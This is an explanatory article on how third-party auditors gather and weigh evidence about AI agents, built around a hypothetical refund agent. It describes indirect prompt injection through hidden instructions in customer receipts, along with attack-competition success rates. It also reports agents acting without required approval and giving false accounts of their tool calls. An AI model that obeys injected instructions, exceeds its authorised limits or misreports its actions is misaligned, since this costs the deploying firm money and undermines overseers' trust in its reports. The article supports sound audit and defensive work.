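# Evidence and traceability in third-party security audits of AI agents

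## What an audit of an AI agent examines

In a third-party security audit of an AI agent, an outside firm examines the measures a company has put around the agent to prevent harm. The firm checks evidence about those measures against written requirements and reports how far the company meets them. Auditors worked this way long before AI. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering evidence and judging it against set requirements. It also sorts audits by who conducts them. A company conducts a first-party audit on itself, a customer conducts a second-party audit on a supplier, and an independent organisation, such as a certification firm or a regulator, conducts a third-party audit.

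### The agent and the system around it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through tools, which are programs the model can call. An agentic system includes the agent and its prompts, tools, memory, permissions, human approvals and operating environment. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which writes a private standard for auditing agents, urges regulators to distinguish between the two terms. AIUC sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

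Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider a program more of an agent when its goal is vaguer, its effects are more direct, its behavior is more goal-directed and it plans further ahead. They contrast a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide on with a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone approving each step. In their view, the classifier needs only a conventional audit of the model.

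A hypothetical online retailer has a customer-service agent that answers messages and can issue refunds. Real financial firms already use agents in customer service, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

| Part | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | One named version of a commercial model, which an outside supplier hosts |
| Prompt | Standing instructions with the refund policy and the cases to pass to an employee |
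| Tools | Order lookup, a reader for customers' attachments, a payment tool |
| Permissions | An account of its own that can read orders and send refunds to the card used for the purchase |
| Limits | $200 in refunds per order |
| Approval points | An employee must approve any refund that takes an order past $200 |

These settings define what AIUC calls the operating envelope: the goals, users, data, tools, actions, limits and approval rules within which the company has authorised the agent to work. A $150 refund for a broken lamp falls inside the envelope, but a $900 refund that no employee has approved falls outside it. A $20 gift voucher also falls outside, because nobody authorised the agent to issue vouchers. An auditor needs the envelope in writing before testing starts, because otherwise there is no basis for calling a particular refund unauthorised.

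### Why a review of the model is not enough

Suppose the model's supplier has tested it extensively and found that it almost never breaks a spending limit stated in its prompt. The auditor learns little from this about the retailer's agent, because the retailer may have left the limit out of the prompt, connected a second payment tool with no cap, or given the agent's account administrator rights. Conversely, if the payment tool itself enforces the $200 limit, even an easily fooled model cannot exceed it through that tool unless an employee approves the refund.

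AIUC concludes that an assessment of the foundation model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". For the same reason, it accepts a supplier's certificates and published test summaries as background to a review of the deployment, but not as a replacement for one. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in such reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. It calls judging the whole from a component assessed in isolation an abstraction error. Two of the paper's many authors work at AIUC, so this support is not entirely independent. The refund agent is also evidence for the argument, because its permissions and cap are part of the retailer's system and no test of the model could examine them.

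A review can also be too broad to show whether a particular agent is secure. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers the policies and governance of a whole organisation. A retailer could govern AI well and still misconfigure one agent. Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, describes that standard as applying to a specific deployment (*What is AIUC-1?*, 2026).

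Model-level results still have some use in a deployment review because they help the auditor judge how often the agent is likely to attempt bad refunds, and therefore how much the deployment relies on the payment tool to stop them.

### From risk to conclusion

An audit starts from a risk. For the refund agent, to borrow an example from AIUC's response, the risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The risk leads to a control objective, which is the specific target against which the auditor judges the controls. Here, the objective is that the agent uses only approved tools, within the limits set for it.

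A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit the risk. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, distinguishes preventive from detective controls. The $200 cap is preventive. An employee's daily check of refunds against the orders behind them is a detective control, which operates after the money has gone.

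The criteria are the written requirements that the auditor applies. One criterion might require human approval before the agent pays out more than its authorised amount per order. A claim is the company's own statement that a control exists or works. For example, a retailer might claim that its payment tool rejects any refund above $200.

The auditor then gathers evidence, which can range from an employee's answer in an interview to the result of an attempted overpayment. ISO defines audit evidence as information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. Suppose the auditor requests a refund of $201 and the tool rejects it. The auditor then requests two refunds of $150 on a single order, and the tool pays both. The retailer's claim was true as worded, but the retailer does not meet the criterion. The result of comparing evidence with a criterion is called a finding, in this case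 a finding of nonconformity. The auditor reaches a conclusion last, after weighing all the findings against the purpose of the audit.

### Design, operation and time

The payment tool in that test worked as programmed, checking each payment separately and never adding them up. The PCAOB calls this a deficiency in design, meaning that the control would miss its objective even if it operated as intended. A missing control is also a design deficiency. A deficiency in operation occurs when a sound control does not work as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

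Suppose the retailer repairs the tool so that it totals the refunds on each order. In March an engineer switches the check off during an outage and forgets to switch it back on for nine days. The control's design is adequate, but the control did not operate effectively for the whole of March. An auditor who looks only at the settings on 30 April will find the check switched on and have no reason to suspect that it had been off.

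A reader has to know whether a report covers a single date or a period. SOC 2, a common US report on the controls of technology suppliers, comes in both forms. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains that a Type 1 report does not assess whether controls operate effectively, whereas a Type 2 report covers a defined period, commonly 12 months. Even when auditors give an opinion on a company's financial controls as of a single date, the PCAOB requires evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period beforehand.

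### Related products, and the people involved

Companies sometimes offer similar products, such as model evaluations and penetration tests, in place of an audit. A model evaluation scores how a model, or an agent built on it, performs on a fixed set of tasks, usually in a test environment rather than a particular company's system. In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a system and list the weaknesses they find. An auditor can use the list as evidence, but the specialists may not have examined everything the audit criteria cover. For example, they might show that a forged receipt produces a payment without checking whether the retailer keeps a record of who approved what.

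An attestation report is an independent accountant's signed opinion on a company's claims. Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, describes SOC 2 this way, and arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, notes that the process ends in a report, not a certificate. A certificate is a shorter document in which a certifying body declares that a company or system meets stated criteria. AIUC warns against treating certification as a synonym for assurance, which it defines as an evidence-based assessment of whether the controls on one defined deployment are well designed and, where relevant, working. It adds that neither guarantees safety. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a similar caution about the audit method they propose, since auditors can conduct an audit well and still ask the wrong questions.

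In the example, the retailer is the audited company, an outside firm is the auditor, and a standards body or private organisation writes the criteria. The reader of the report may be an insurer or a business partner deciding whether to rely on the agent, and will seldom see the evidence itself. ISO also names an audit client, the party that requests the audit, which may be the retailer, a customer or a regulator. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. For example, AIUC writes the criteria for AIUC-1, runs its technical tests and issues its certificates, while accredited firms such as Schellman audit the controls. AIUC leaves the decision to use the agent to the institution that deploys it.

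### Why agents strain ordinary audits

Auditors of conventional software can often rely on an earlier test. Under PCAOB's standard, if a fully automated control has not changed since the auditor last tested it, and the company's controls over program changes and access are sound, the auditor may conclude without repeating the test that the control still works. This rule fits the cap in the retailer's payment tool well because the cap is ordinary code, but it does not fit the agent's own behaviour. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that the same test of an agent may pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system.

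*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this variation can be. It gave agents 100 everyday tasks in workplaces with simulated colleagues and ran each task three times. The best agent solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time. In one task, the agent worked as a television programming director and had to wait for a sales manager's written approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It passed every check in one run but made the offer without approval in the other two. This was a test of workplace judgement, not a security audit, but the rule the agent broke has the same form as the retailer's approval point. An auditor who ran that task once might have seen only the clean run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore calls for repeated tests, with more runs where results vary or mistakes would have serious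 consequences.

An agent can take different actions from one run to the next, even when the result is the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcomes from consistency of actions, and notes that changing sequences of actions complicate compliance audits. For example, a refund agent might look up an order before paying in one run and pay first in another. If the customer was owed the money, both runs end with a correct refund, and an auditor can see the difference only in the record of actions.

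Agents also read text that outsiders wrote. A customer could attach a receipt containing a hidden instruction to refund the full price of an order, and the model may act on it as if it came from the retailer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of such hijacking in January when it asked for ways to secure agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The attackers could watch the whole conversation, which a retailer's customer normally could not, so these rates don't predict how often attacks on the refund agent would succeed. They still mean that an auditor has to treat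 documents and tool results as possible routes of attack.

The retailer does not control the model it rents, and the supplier may withdraw the audited version a month after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time can mislead within days or weeks. AIUC's list of changes that should prompt a reassessment includes changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions and approval thresholds. If the retailer changes only the model, the code behind the $200 cap stays the same, and the auditor's test of it may still hold. But the hostile-receipt tests were run on a model the retailer no longer uses.

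## Asserted evidence and tested evidence

The retailer has repaired its payment tool and now claims that, without an employee's approval, the tool rejects any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above $200. A manager can repeat this claim in an interview, and the retailer can write it into a policy. The interview statement and the written policy are both asserted evidence, which describes a control without showing it in operation. Tested evidence is the result of a procedure that exercised the control and could have shown it to fail.

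Some evidence meets only half of that definition. An interview could count against the control, because the manager might admit that an engineer switched the limit off on Tuesday, but nobody sends a refund request to the payment tool. If the auditor requests a $50 refund, the tool runs, but it would pay with the limit on or off. An unapproved request for $201 meets the whole definition, because a payment would show that the limit had failed.

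### The rules auditors inherited

SP 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to assessing security controls (NIST, 2022), gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. As NIST defines them, examining includes inspecting, observing and analysing, interviewing means holding discussions with people, and testing means exercising something "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior".

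*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these methods for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. It sorts what an assessor looks at into documents, mechanisms (hardware or software safeguards), activities that people carry out, and the people themselves. An assessor can examine a document or ask someone about it, but can test only mechanisms and activities. In a worked example on administrator accounts, the list of things to examine includes the access policy, the configuration settings and the audit records, while the list of things to test has one entry, the mechanism that enforces the restriction. For the refund agent, that entry would be the payment tool.

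Assessors who follow Ross and Pillitteri record each result as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". They may also record "other than satisfied" when they could not get enough information to decide, so missing evidence is not recorded as a pass.

Financial auditors come at the problem through the quality of evidence. PCAOB's *AS 1105* binds auditors of US public companies, not auditors of AI agents, but most of its rules carry over. It requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is a matter of quantity: the auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less as the quality improves. Appropriateness is a matter of quality, and has two parts:

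- **Relevance** is how closely the evidence bears on the control. It depends on whether the procedure tests the control directly, when the auditor carries it out and how detailed the information is.
- **Reliability** depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original and not a copy.

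An auditor needs evidence that is both reliable and relevant. The $50 refund is highly reliable evidence because the auditor made the request and watched the result, but it has almost no relevance to a $200 limit.

Under the same standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If ten managers describe the limit in the same words, the auditor has little more evidence than if one had. The standard also states that inquiry of company personnel alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. Even honest managers can be wrong. During the nine days in March when the check was off, a manager who had not heard about the outage would have told the auditor that it was on.

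The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for public company auditors, applies similar reasoning to reviews. A sign-off by itself gives little or no evidence that a review worked, so auditors typically look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate problems. The retailer's approval point is one such review. A record that an employee approved a $900 refund four seconds after the request arrived shows that someone approved it, but not that they checked it. The auditor learns more by submitting a $900 refund request without a genuine order and seeing whether the employee refuses it.

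### One limit, seven items of evidence

An auditor of the refund agent might collect all of the following about the $200 limit.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's statement | What the manager believes | Whether the belief is correct | A source that does not depend on the manager |
| Written policy | The retailer decided on a limit | Whether anyone built it | A link from the policy to the setting that enforces it |
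| Screenshot of the configuration | A screen once showed the figure 200 | Which system it was, when, and whether anyone edited the image | The auditor reads the setting directly |
| Configuration read by the auditor | The live setting was 200 at that moment | Whether the tool applies it correctly, and what it was on other days | The code, the history of changes, an attempted overpayment |
| Sample of past tool-call records | How the tool handled those requests | Whether any of them challenged the limit | Every order with refunds above $200, matched to payment data |
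| Test report the vendor commissioned | What the testers reported about one version | What they left out, and whether that version is still running | Raw results, and repeats by the auditor |
| Auditor's own attempts to exceed the limit | How the tool responded to those attempts | Attacks nobody tried, and other dates | More varied attempts, repeated after changes |

The manager's statement is still a useful source of leads. The auditor can learn from it which engineer maintains the tool, or that the holiday team works under a different limit. If the manager says the limit is $200 and the policy sets it at $250, the PCAOB rules require the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the conflict.

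The screenshot and the auditor's own reading may show the same number on the same screen. The auditor's reading is better evidence because nobody at the retailer chose what to capture, but it still doesn't show how the tool behaves. Before the repair, the setting would have read $200 while the tool paid two refunds of $150 on one order.

Past records are harder to classify. In the refund example it gave the Financial Stability Board, AIUC groups tool-call records with settings and limits as "implementation evidence" and reserves "independent test evidence" for an assessment that attempts unauthorised actions. The PCAOB standard, by contrast, lists inspecting records for evidence of authorisation as an example of a test of controls. The disagreement matters less once the auditor looks at what the records contain. If a customer asked for $340 and the tool held the payment until an employee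 approved it, the record is tested evidence, even though the request came from a customer. The request was above the limit, so the auditor could have found a payment with no approval. A record of a $40 refund is not tested evidence, because the request was too small to trigger the limit.

The auditor's choice of records therefore matters. Say the retailer paid 6,000 refunds in April and 60 of them took an order past $200. A random sample of 60 records has about a 55% chance of containing none of those refunds. The auditor would do better to select all 60 refunds that took an order past $200. The PCAOB standard allows this as a selection of specific items, provided the auditor does not project the result onto the other 5,940.

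That approach works only if the records are complete. The PCAOB standard requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces itself, or to test the controls over them. The auditor could compare April's total in the tool-call records with the total on the payment processor's statement. If the retailer supplies the statement as a file, a newer paragraph of the standard requires the auditor to understand how the retailer received and kept it, and to check the file for changes or test the controls that protect it. An auditor who gets the statement directly from the processor avoids most of this work. The newer paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025).

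A commissioned test report describes tests that someone else ran, so it is asserted evidence until the auditor has seen the raw results or repeated some of the tests. Whether the retailer or the agent's vendor paid for the report makes little difference to this classification. The PCAOB standard's appendix on specialists engaged by a company formally excludes information technology specialists, but its questions suit a penetration tester well. They cover the specialist's qualifications, whether the company could influence the conclusions, what data and methods the specialist used, and what the report disclaims. For example, a report might record no successful attacks because the contract put the payment tool out of scope.

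Some audit procedures let an auditor rely on reports of tests without running any. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), one step in checking how an application filters its inputs is to confirm that specialists periodically attack it with AI-specific techniques. An auditor can complete that step by reading the specialists' reports, without sending the application any hostile inputs.

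The auditor's own attempts amount to a small penetration test, but they can easily test the wrong control. Suppose the auditor poses as a customer and asks for $900, and the agent declines. The model never called the payment tool, so the attempt tested the prompt and the model but not the $200 limit. To test the limit, the auditor has to call the payment tool through the agent's account, first requesting $201, then making two requests for $150 on one order. The auditor might also send two more requests at the same instant, in case the tool approves each before it has counted the other.

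### Evidence that looks tested

A log can cover a month of real operation without showing whether the limit works. The retailer might hand over a log in which no order exceeds $200 without approval. If nobody asked for more than $200 that month, the log would look the same with the limit switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the reasoning errors that reviewers find in safety claims.

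The weight of a piece of evidence depends on the ratio of its probability if the control works to its probability if the control does not. If nobody challenged the limit during a month, the log would be clean whether or not the limit worked. The ratio is then 1, and the auditor should be no more confident in the limit than before. If the log instead shows the tool rejecting 60 unapproved requests, the ratio is very large, because a tool with no working limit would have paid them.

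The auditor also has to find out whether the tool records rejections. If it logs only completed payments, a month with 60 blocked requests looks the same as a month with none. The simplest way to test a log that shows no rejections is to send the tool a request it should reject. The auditor can test the employee's daily refund check in a similar way. If the check has found no bad refunds for a month, the auditor can plant one, or independently repeat the check for several of those days and compare the results.

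In a staged demonstration, the retailer's engineers share a screen, request $201 and show the tool rejecting it. This exercises the limit, but the engineers picked a case they knew would pass and may have run it beforehand. According to the PCAOB standard, observation is evidence only about the moment it takes place, and people may perform a process differently when watched. Engineers can also try requests until they find one the agent handles well. A demonstration becomes tested evidence when the auditor chooses the order, the amount and the wording on the spot, even if an engineer does the typing.

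A certificate from another auditor proves only that the auditor reached a conclusion. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to obtain existing reports, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and to check whether their scope included AI-specific risks. The full report is much more useful than the certificate because it may describe the tests and their results. Its testing can be better than the retailer's auditor could afford. Ross and Pillitteri point out that testing firms can examine a commercial product in greater depth when customers will install it in hundreds of thousands of systems. If the supplier of the payment software has a report showing that its refund cap works, the auditor may reasonably rely on it for the code after confirming that it covers the version the retailer uses. The report doesn't cover the amount the retailer entered as the cap, which could be $20,000.

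Companies often prefer that auditors test a staging copy, a duplicate of the live system kept for trials. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators reach the system as its users do, with the same tools, guardrails, input and output filters and memory, and that the tools respond as the real ones would. It also recommends isolating the test environment so that tests do not affect live services. Doing both is hard with a retailer's refund agent, because the payment tool is the part the retailer is most likely to replace with a harmless imitation.

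A test in the copy provides tested evidence about the copy. The claim that the live system matches the copy remains asserted until the auditor compares their software versions, settings and permissions. With the retailer's consent, the auditor can then repeat a few cases on the live tool, using an order the auditor placed and paid for.

### The agent's account of its own conduct

An auditor can also question the agent. It might explain a $180 refund by saying that it opened the order, confirmed the delivery date and applied the rule on broken goods. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that such summaries can supplement other records but that institutions should treat them as "unverified explanations". AIUC had found the Board's draft guidance inconsistent because several passages encouraged firms to log or trace a model's reasoning, while an annex acknowledged that the reasoning a model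 displays may not reflect the steps it took.

AIUC asked the Board to favour execution records instead. These cover the agent's inputs and outputs, the content it retrieved, its tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions it used, the outcomes of policy checks, any human approvals or overrides, and what happened as a result. AIUC also objects to storing full reasoning traces because they can expose private or proprietary information.

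For the $180 refund, the execution record might show a call to the payment tool but no order lookup. The explanation would then be false, regardless of what produced it. Singapore AISI recommends measuring how consistently an agent's claims match its actions, and lists false claims of having taken an action as one way autonomous systems fail. An auditor could compare the agent's explanations of 50 refunds with its tool calls. Any mismatches would be tested evidence about the agent's reporting. That reporting matters to the retailer because an employee who approves a $900 refund may read little besides the agent's summary of the case.

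Execution records show what an agent did more clearly than why. If an agent issues a refund after processing a receipt that contains a hidden instruction, the record alone may not establish whether the instruction caused the refund. The model's explanation can suggest an answer, which the auditor can test by running the case repeatedly with and without the instruction. If the refunds stop when the instruction is removed, the auditor has evidence of the cause that doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

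### Checking the company's tests or running new ones

An outside assessor can check a company's tests of its own system or test the system afresh. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first approach confirmation and the second robustness. In confirmation, the assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support the conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses different methods, often of its own design, and may attack the system. The Forum's report deals with severe risks from the most capable models and describes the practices of its members, which are the companies being assessed. The distinction is equally useful for more ordinary risks, such as an agent exceeding its refund limit.

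Imagine that the retailer sent its payment tool 50 unapproved requests before the repair, each for a single payment above $200, and the tool rejected all of them. The Forum describes three ways to confirm a result like this:

- In **replication testing**, the auditor runs the same 50 requests again. This could expose a scoring mistake, but the tool would reject all 50 again, and the flaw that let two $150 payments through would stay hidden.
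- In a **methodology review**, the auditor studies the design of the test and may notice that no case involved two payments on one order.
- In a **holistic review**, the auditor follows the reasoning from the results to the claim, and may object that 50 rejected single payments do not show that the tool limits the total for each order.

Unlike a review of documents or methodology, replication produces tested evidence, but it inherits the blind spots of the original test. Either review could lead the auditor to the flaw, but neither involves sending the tool a request. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe a system's intended design, not how it operates in practice, and that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run. An auditor who designs new attacks might try two payments early on and produce an actual overpayment.

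Independent testing is not always the better choice. According to the Forum, outside methods vary in quality, results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and even expert teams can miss vulnerabilities. The retailer's engineers may know about an old bulk-refund function that skips the limit, which an outsider might never guess. An auditor who first studies the company's own tests can focus on cases nobody has tried. The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough when a model is far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near or past one might benefit from both confirmation and independent testing. By analogy, a retailer might rely on confirmation alone if its agent could only give out $5 vouchers.

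### Whether the line is one of degree

The boundary between asserted and tested evidence can look arbitrary. NIST (2016) counts an automated comparison of a system's desired and actual state as a use of the test method. By that rule, a script that reads the refund setting and compares it with 200 counts as a test, although no refund reaches the payment tool. Ross and Pillitteri attach degrees of depth and coverage to every method, including interviews, and the PCAOB standard ranks evidence as more or less reliable. On this view, the seven items in the table differ only in degree, and the auditor could draw the line almost anywhere.

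The objection is right that good asserted evidence can be stronger than a poor test. The limit is ordinary code, so an auditor who reads the code and the live setting can work out how the tool should treat any amount, while one rejected request only shows how it treated one amount. This is a reason to record an item's strength separately from whether it is asserted or tested.

But testing and reading also differ in kind. When the tool rejects a request for $201, the result depends on everything between the request and the money, including the code, the setting, the account's permissions and the version that is running. A fault in any of them can change the outcome, even if the auditor never suspected it. A reading covers only the parts that the auditor thought to read. The auditor can build a very good prediction of what the tool will do from more readings, but only sending a request tests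 that prediction. NIST's broader use of "test" makes sense for a criterion about the setting itself, such as a rule that the figure must be 200, but the retailer's criterion is about refunds.

For some controls, a document is the right evidence and a test would add nothing. AIUC-1 requires companies to document plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly false statements by the AI, with an accountable owner for each plan. It also requires them to name who must approve each kind of significant change and to record where they process data. If the criterion is that the retailer has assigned an owner, the auditor needs the document that names one. A signed contract similarly proves that the model's supplier must give 30 days' notice before withdrawing a version.

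Readers often take a contract or a failure plan as proof of more than it shows. A contract that requires a supplier to give notice of version changes does not show that the supplier does so, but the auditor can check whether it gave notice the last time a version changed. A failure plan may state that staff can freeze the agent at any hour. Ross and Pillitteri list exercising an incident response plan among the activities that assessors can test, and AIUC wants firms to test whether staff can pause or constrain an agent. The auditor could ask the retailer to call the on-duty employee at two in the morning and time how long the agent keeps paying refunds. If nobody has run an exercise like that, the auditor can report that the retailer has a plan, but not that the retailer can stop the agent.

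## What a security test of an agent can show

Two auditors might each report that they tested how the refund agent handles receipts with hidden instructions. One attached a hostile receipt to a single message, and the agent ignored it. The other made 900 attempts over two weeks. Both results are tested evidence, but the word "tested" describes only the kind of evidence and not how strong it is, so a reader who sees only that word cannot tell the two audits apart.

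The auditor needs few attempts to test the payment tool's $200 limit because it is ordinary code. Sending the same $201 request 900 times shows hardly more than sending it once. Testing whether the agent follows hidden instructions is harder. The limit would not stop such instructions from getting the agent to refund $150 for a lamp that arrived intact, so below $200 the retailer depends on a model whose behaviour varies from run to run. The auditor therefore has to estimate a failure rate, and readers can learn little from that rate unless the auditor explains how it was obtained.

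### What a test record must state

| Item | Entry for the hostile-receipt test |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Model version and settings, prompt, tools, filters, and any other model that answers in some cases |
| Threat categories | Hidden instructions in receipts, but not stolen employee accounts |
| Number of attempts | 900, made from 30 templates with 30 variants each, including any runs the auditor discarded |
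| Attacker's access and persistence | Writes as a customer, cannot see the prompt or tool calls, may try 15 times per order |
| What counts as failure | The agent requests a refund that the policy does not allow, whether or not the tool pays it |
| Pass threshold, fixed beforehand | 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed |

Even specialists can get a test's configuration wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports on the tests the AI developer ran before releasing the model in September. It corrects an error by Gray Swan, a security firm that ran some of the tests. Gray Swan had labelled earlier runs "without thinking", but the models were using extended reasoning because a default setting had changed.

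The same card shows how a test can measure a different model from the one it names. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% fairly describes that combination of models and filters, but is misleading as a figure for Fable 5.1 alone.

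The auditor should list the threat categories before testing. Ghanem and Al-Bander include this step in their audit protocol so that a third party can check how much of the list the tests covered and repeat a sample of the tests.

A test can give attackers more information than they would have in reality but fewer turns to use it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which attackers knew the exact tool call they had to cause, which a customer would have to guess, but had only one turn to cause it. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. A retailer's customer can reply to the agent for days, so the rates are not an upper bound for the refund agent.

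The definition of failure can change a result by a factor of two. In most of that competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those cases also met the criteria for the reply. The retailer loses the money even if the agent reports the refund, so the higher figure is closer to what its auditor would want.

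*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences, counted an attack in its human competition only if the agent also finished the user's legitimate task. The study's automated attacks did not have to meet that condition, so the human and automated success rates are not directly comparable.

An attack success rate also needs a stated denominator. Participants in the *How Vulnerable* competition could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. As a share of all attempts, the basis the paper uses, the success rate was 3.2%.

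### What a run without failures is worth

Suppose an auditor makes n independent attempts, each with the same probability p of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent withstands all 300 attempts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. For 900 attempts, the bound is about 0.33%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If the agent fell for one hostile receipt in 100, an auditor would see 300 clean attempts only about 5% of the time. A clean run therefore rules out high failure rates with some confidence, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

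A single success in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need about 470 attempts in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 1%. The auditor might instead dismiss the success as a fluke and start again. If the true rate is 1%, a batch of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of containing no successes, so an auditor who runs 20 batches has about a 63% chance of getting at least one such batch to report. Auditors can prevent this selective reporting by fixing the threshold and the number of attempts in advance and reporting every batch.

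The bound also holds only for the kinds of attack in the sample, because the formula assumes that the next attack comes from the same pool as the earlier ones. A test with 900 hostile receipts gives no bound for hostile text in a delivery note, or for a kind of receipt that the auditor never thought of, and a skilled attacker looks for attacks outside the pool. Willison (2026), a software developer, makes this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts had been independent, the formula would give a bound of 0.05%. Willison credits AI developers' training with making such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

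### Why 900 attempts can be worth 58

Attempts are rarely independent. A tester typically writes a few dozen templates and produces variants of each by changing the wording, the product or the amount. If the agent resists one variant, it will probably resist most of the others for the same reason.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect:

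design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts from the same template. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. With 30 variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 900 attempts are equivalent to about 58 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5% rather than 0.33%. By this calculation, the auditor in the table misses the 1% threshold despite seeing no failures.

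Adding more variants of each template would hardly help. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who apply the formula to auditors who make the same mistakes, show that the equivalent number of independent attempts can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a template therefore counts as at most two independent attempts, however many variants it has. Using more templates would help a great deal. If the auditor instead made the 900 attempts from 90 templates with 10 variants each, they would count as about 164 independent attempts, and the bound would be 1.8%.

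These figures are rough, because the design effect describes the precision of an average and only approximately adjusts a zero-failure bound. The auditor also has to assume a value for the correlation, because a run with no failures contains no variation from which to estimate it. If an earlier test of a similar agent produced failures, its results could suggest a value. Otherwise the auditor can report the bounds at both extremes. For 30 templates with 30 variants each, these are 0.33% if the variants are independent and 9.5% if each template counts only once.

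*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* identified a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A tester could therefore have recorded dozens of successes or none, depending on whether they had the template for these attacks.

The correction also applies to published results. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 with the model's strongest safeguards on, across 110 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, but 2.7% if each scenario is counted once. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios, which gives a bound of 2.3% when each scenario is counted once. Readers can apply the same arithmetic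 to the test counts that certifiers advertise.

### Measured attacks on agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one of the largest public tests. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their policies, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent, succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect attacks, through material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time. For prohibited actions, the category closest to an unauthorised refund, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The overall rate was 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, so the two figures must have different denominators.

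The researchers then tested models with a selection of these attacks. Within 10 tries, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the competition.

Newer models do much better. Gray Swan maintains a set of attacks from its public competitions that can cause an agent to make mistakes such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. Anthropic and OpenAI published results on this set in September 2026. Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one try, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% within 15 tries for its new model, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

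| Test | Single-try or overall rate | Rate after repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
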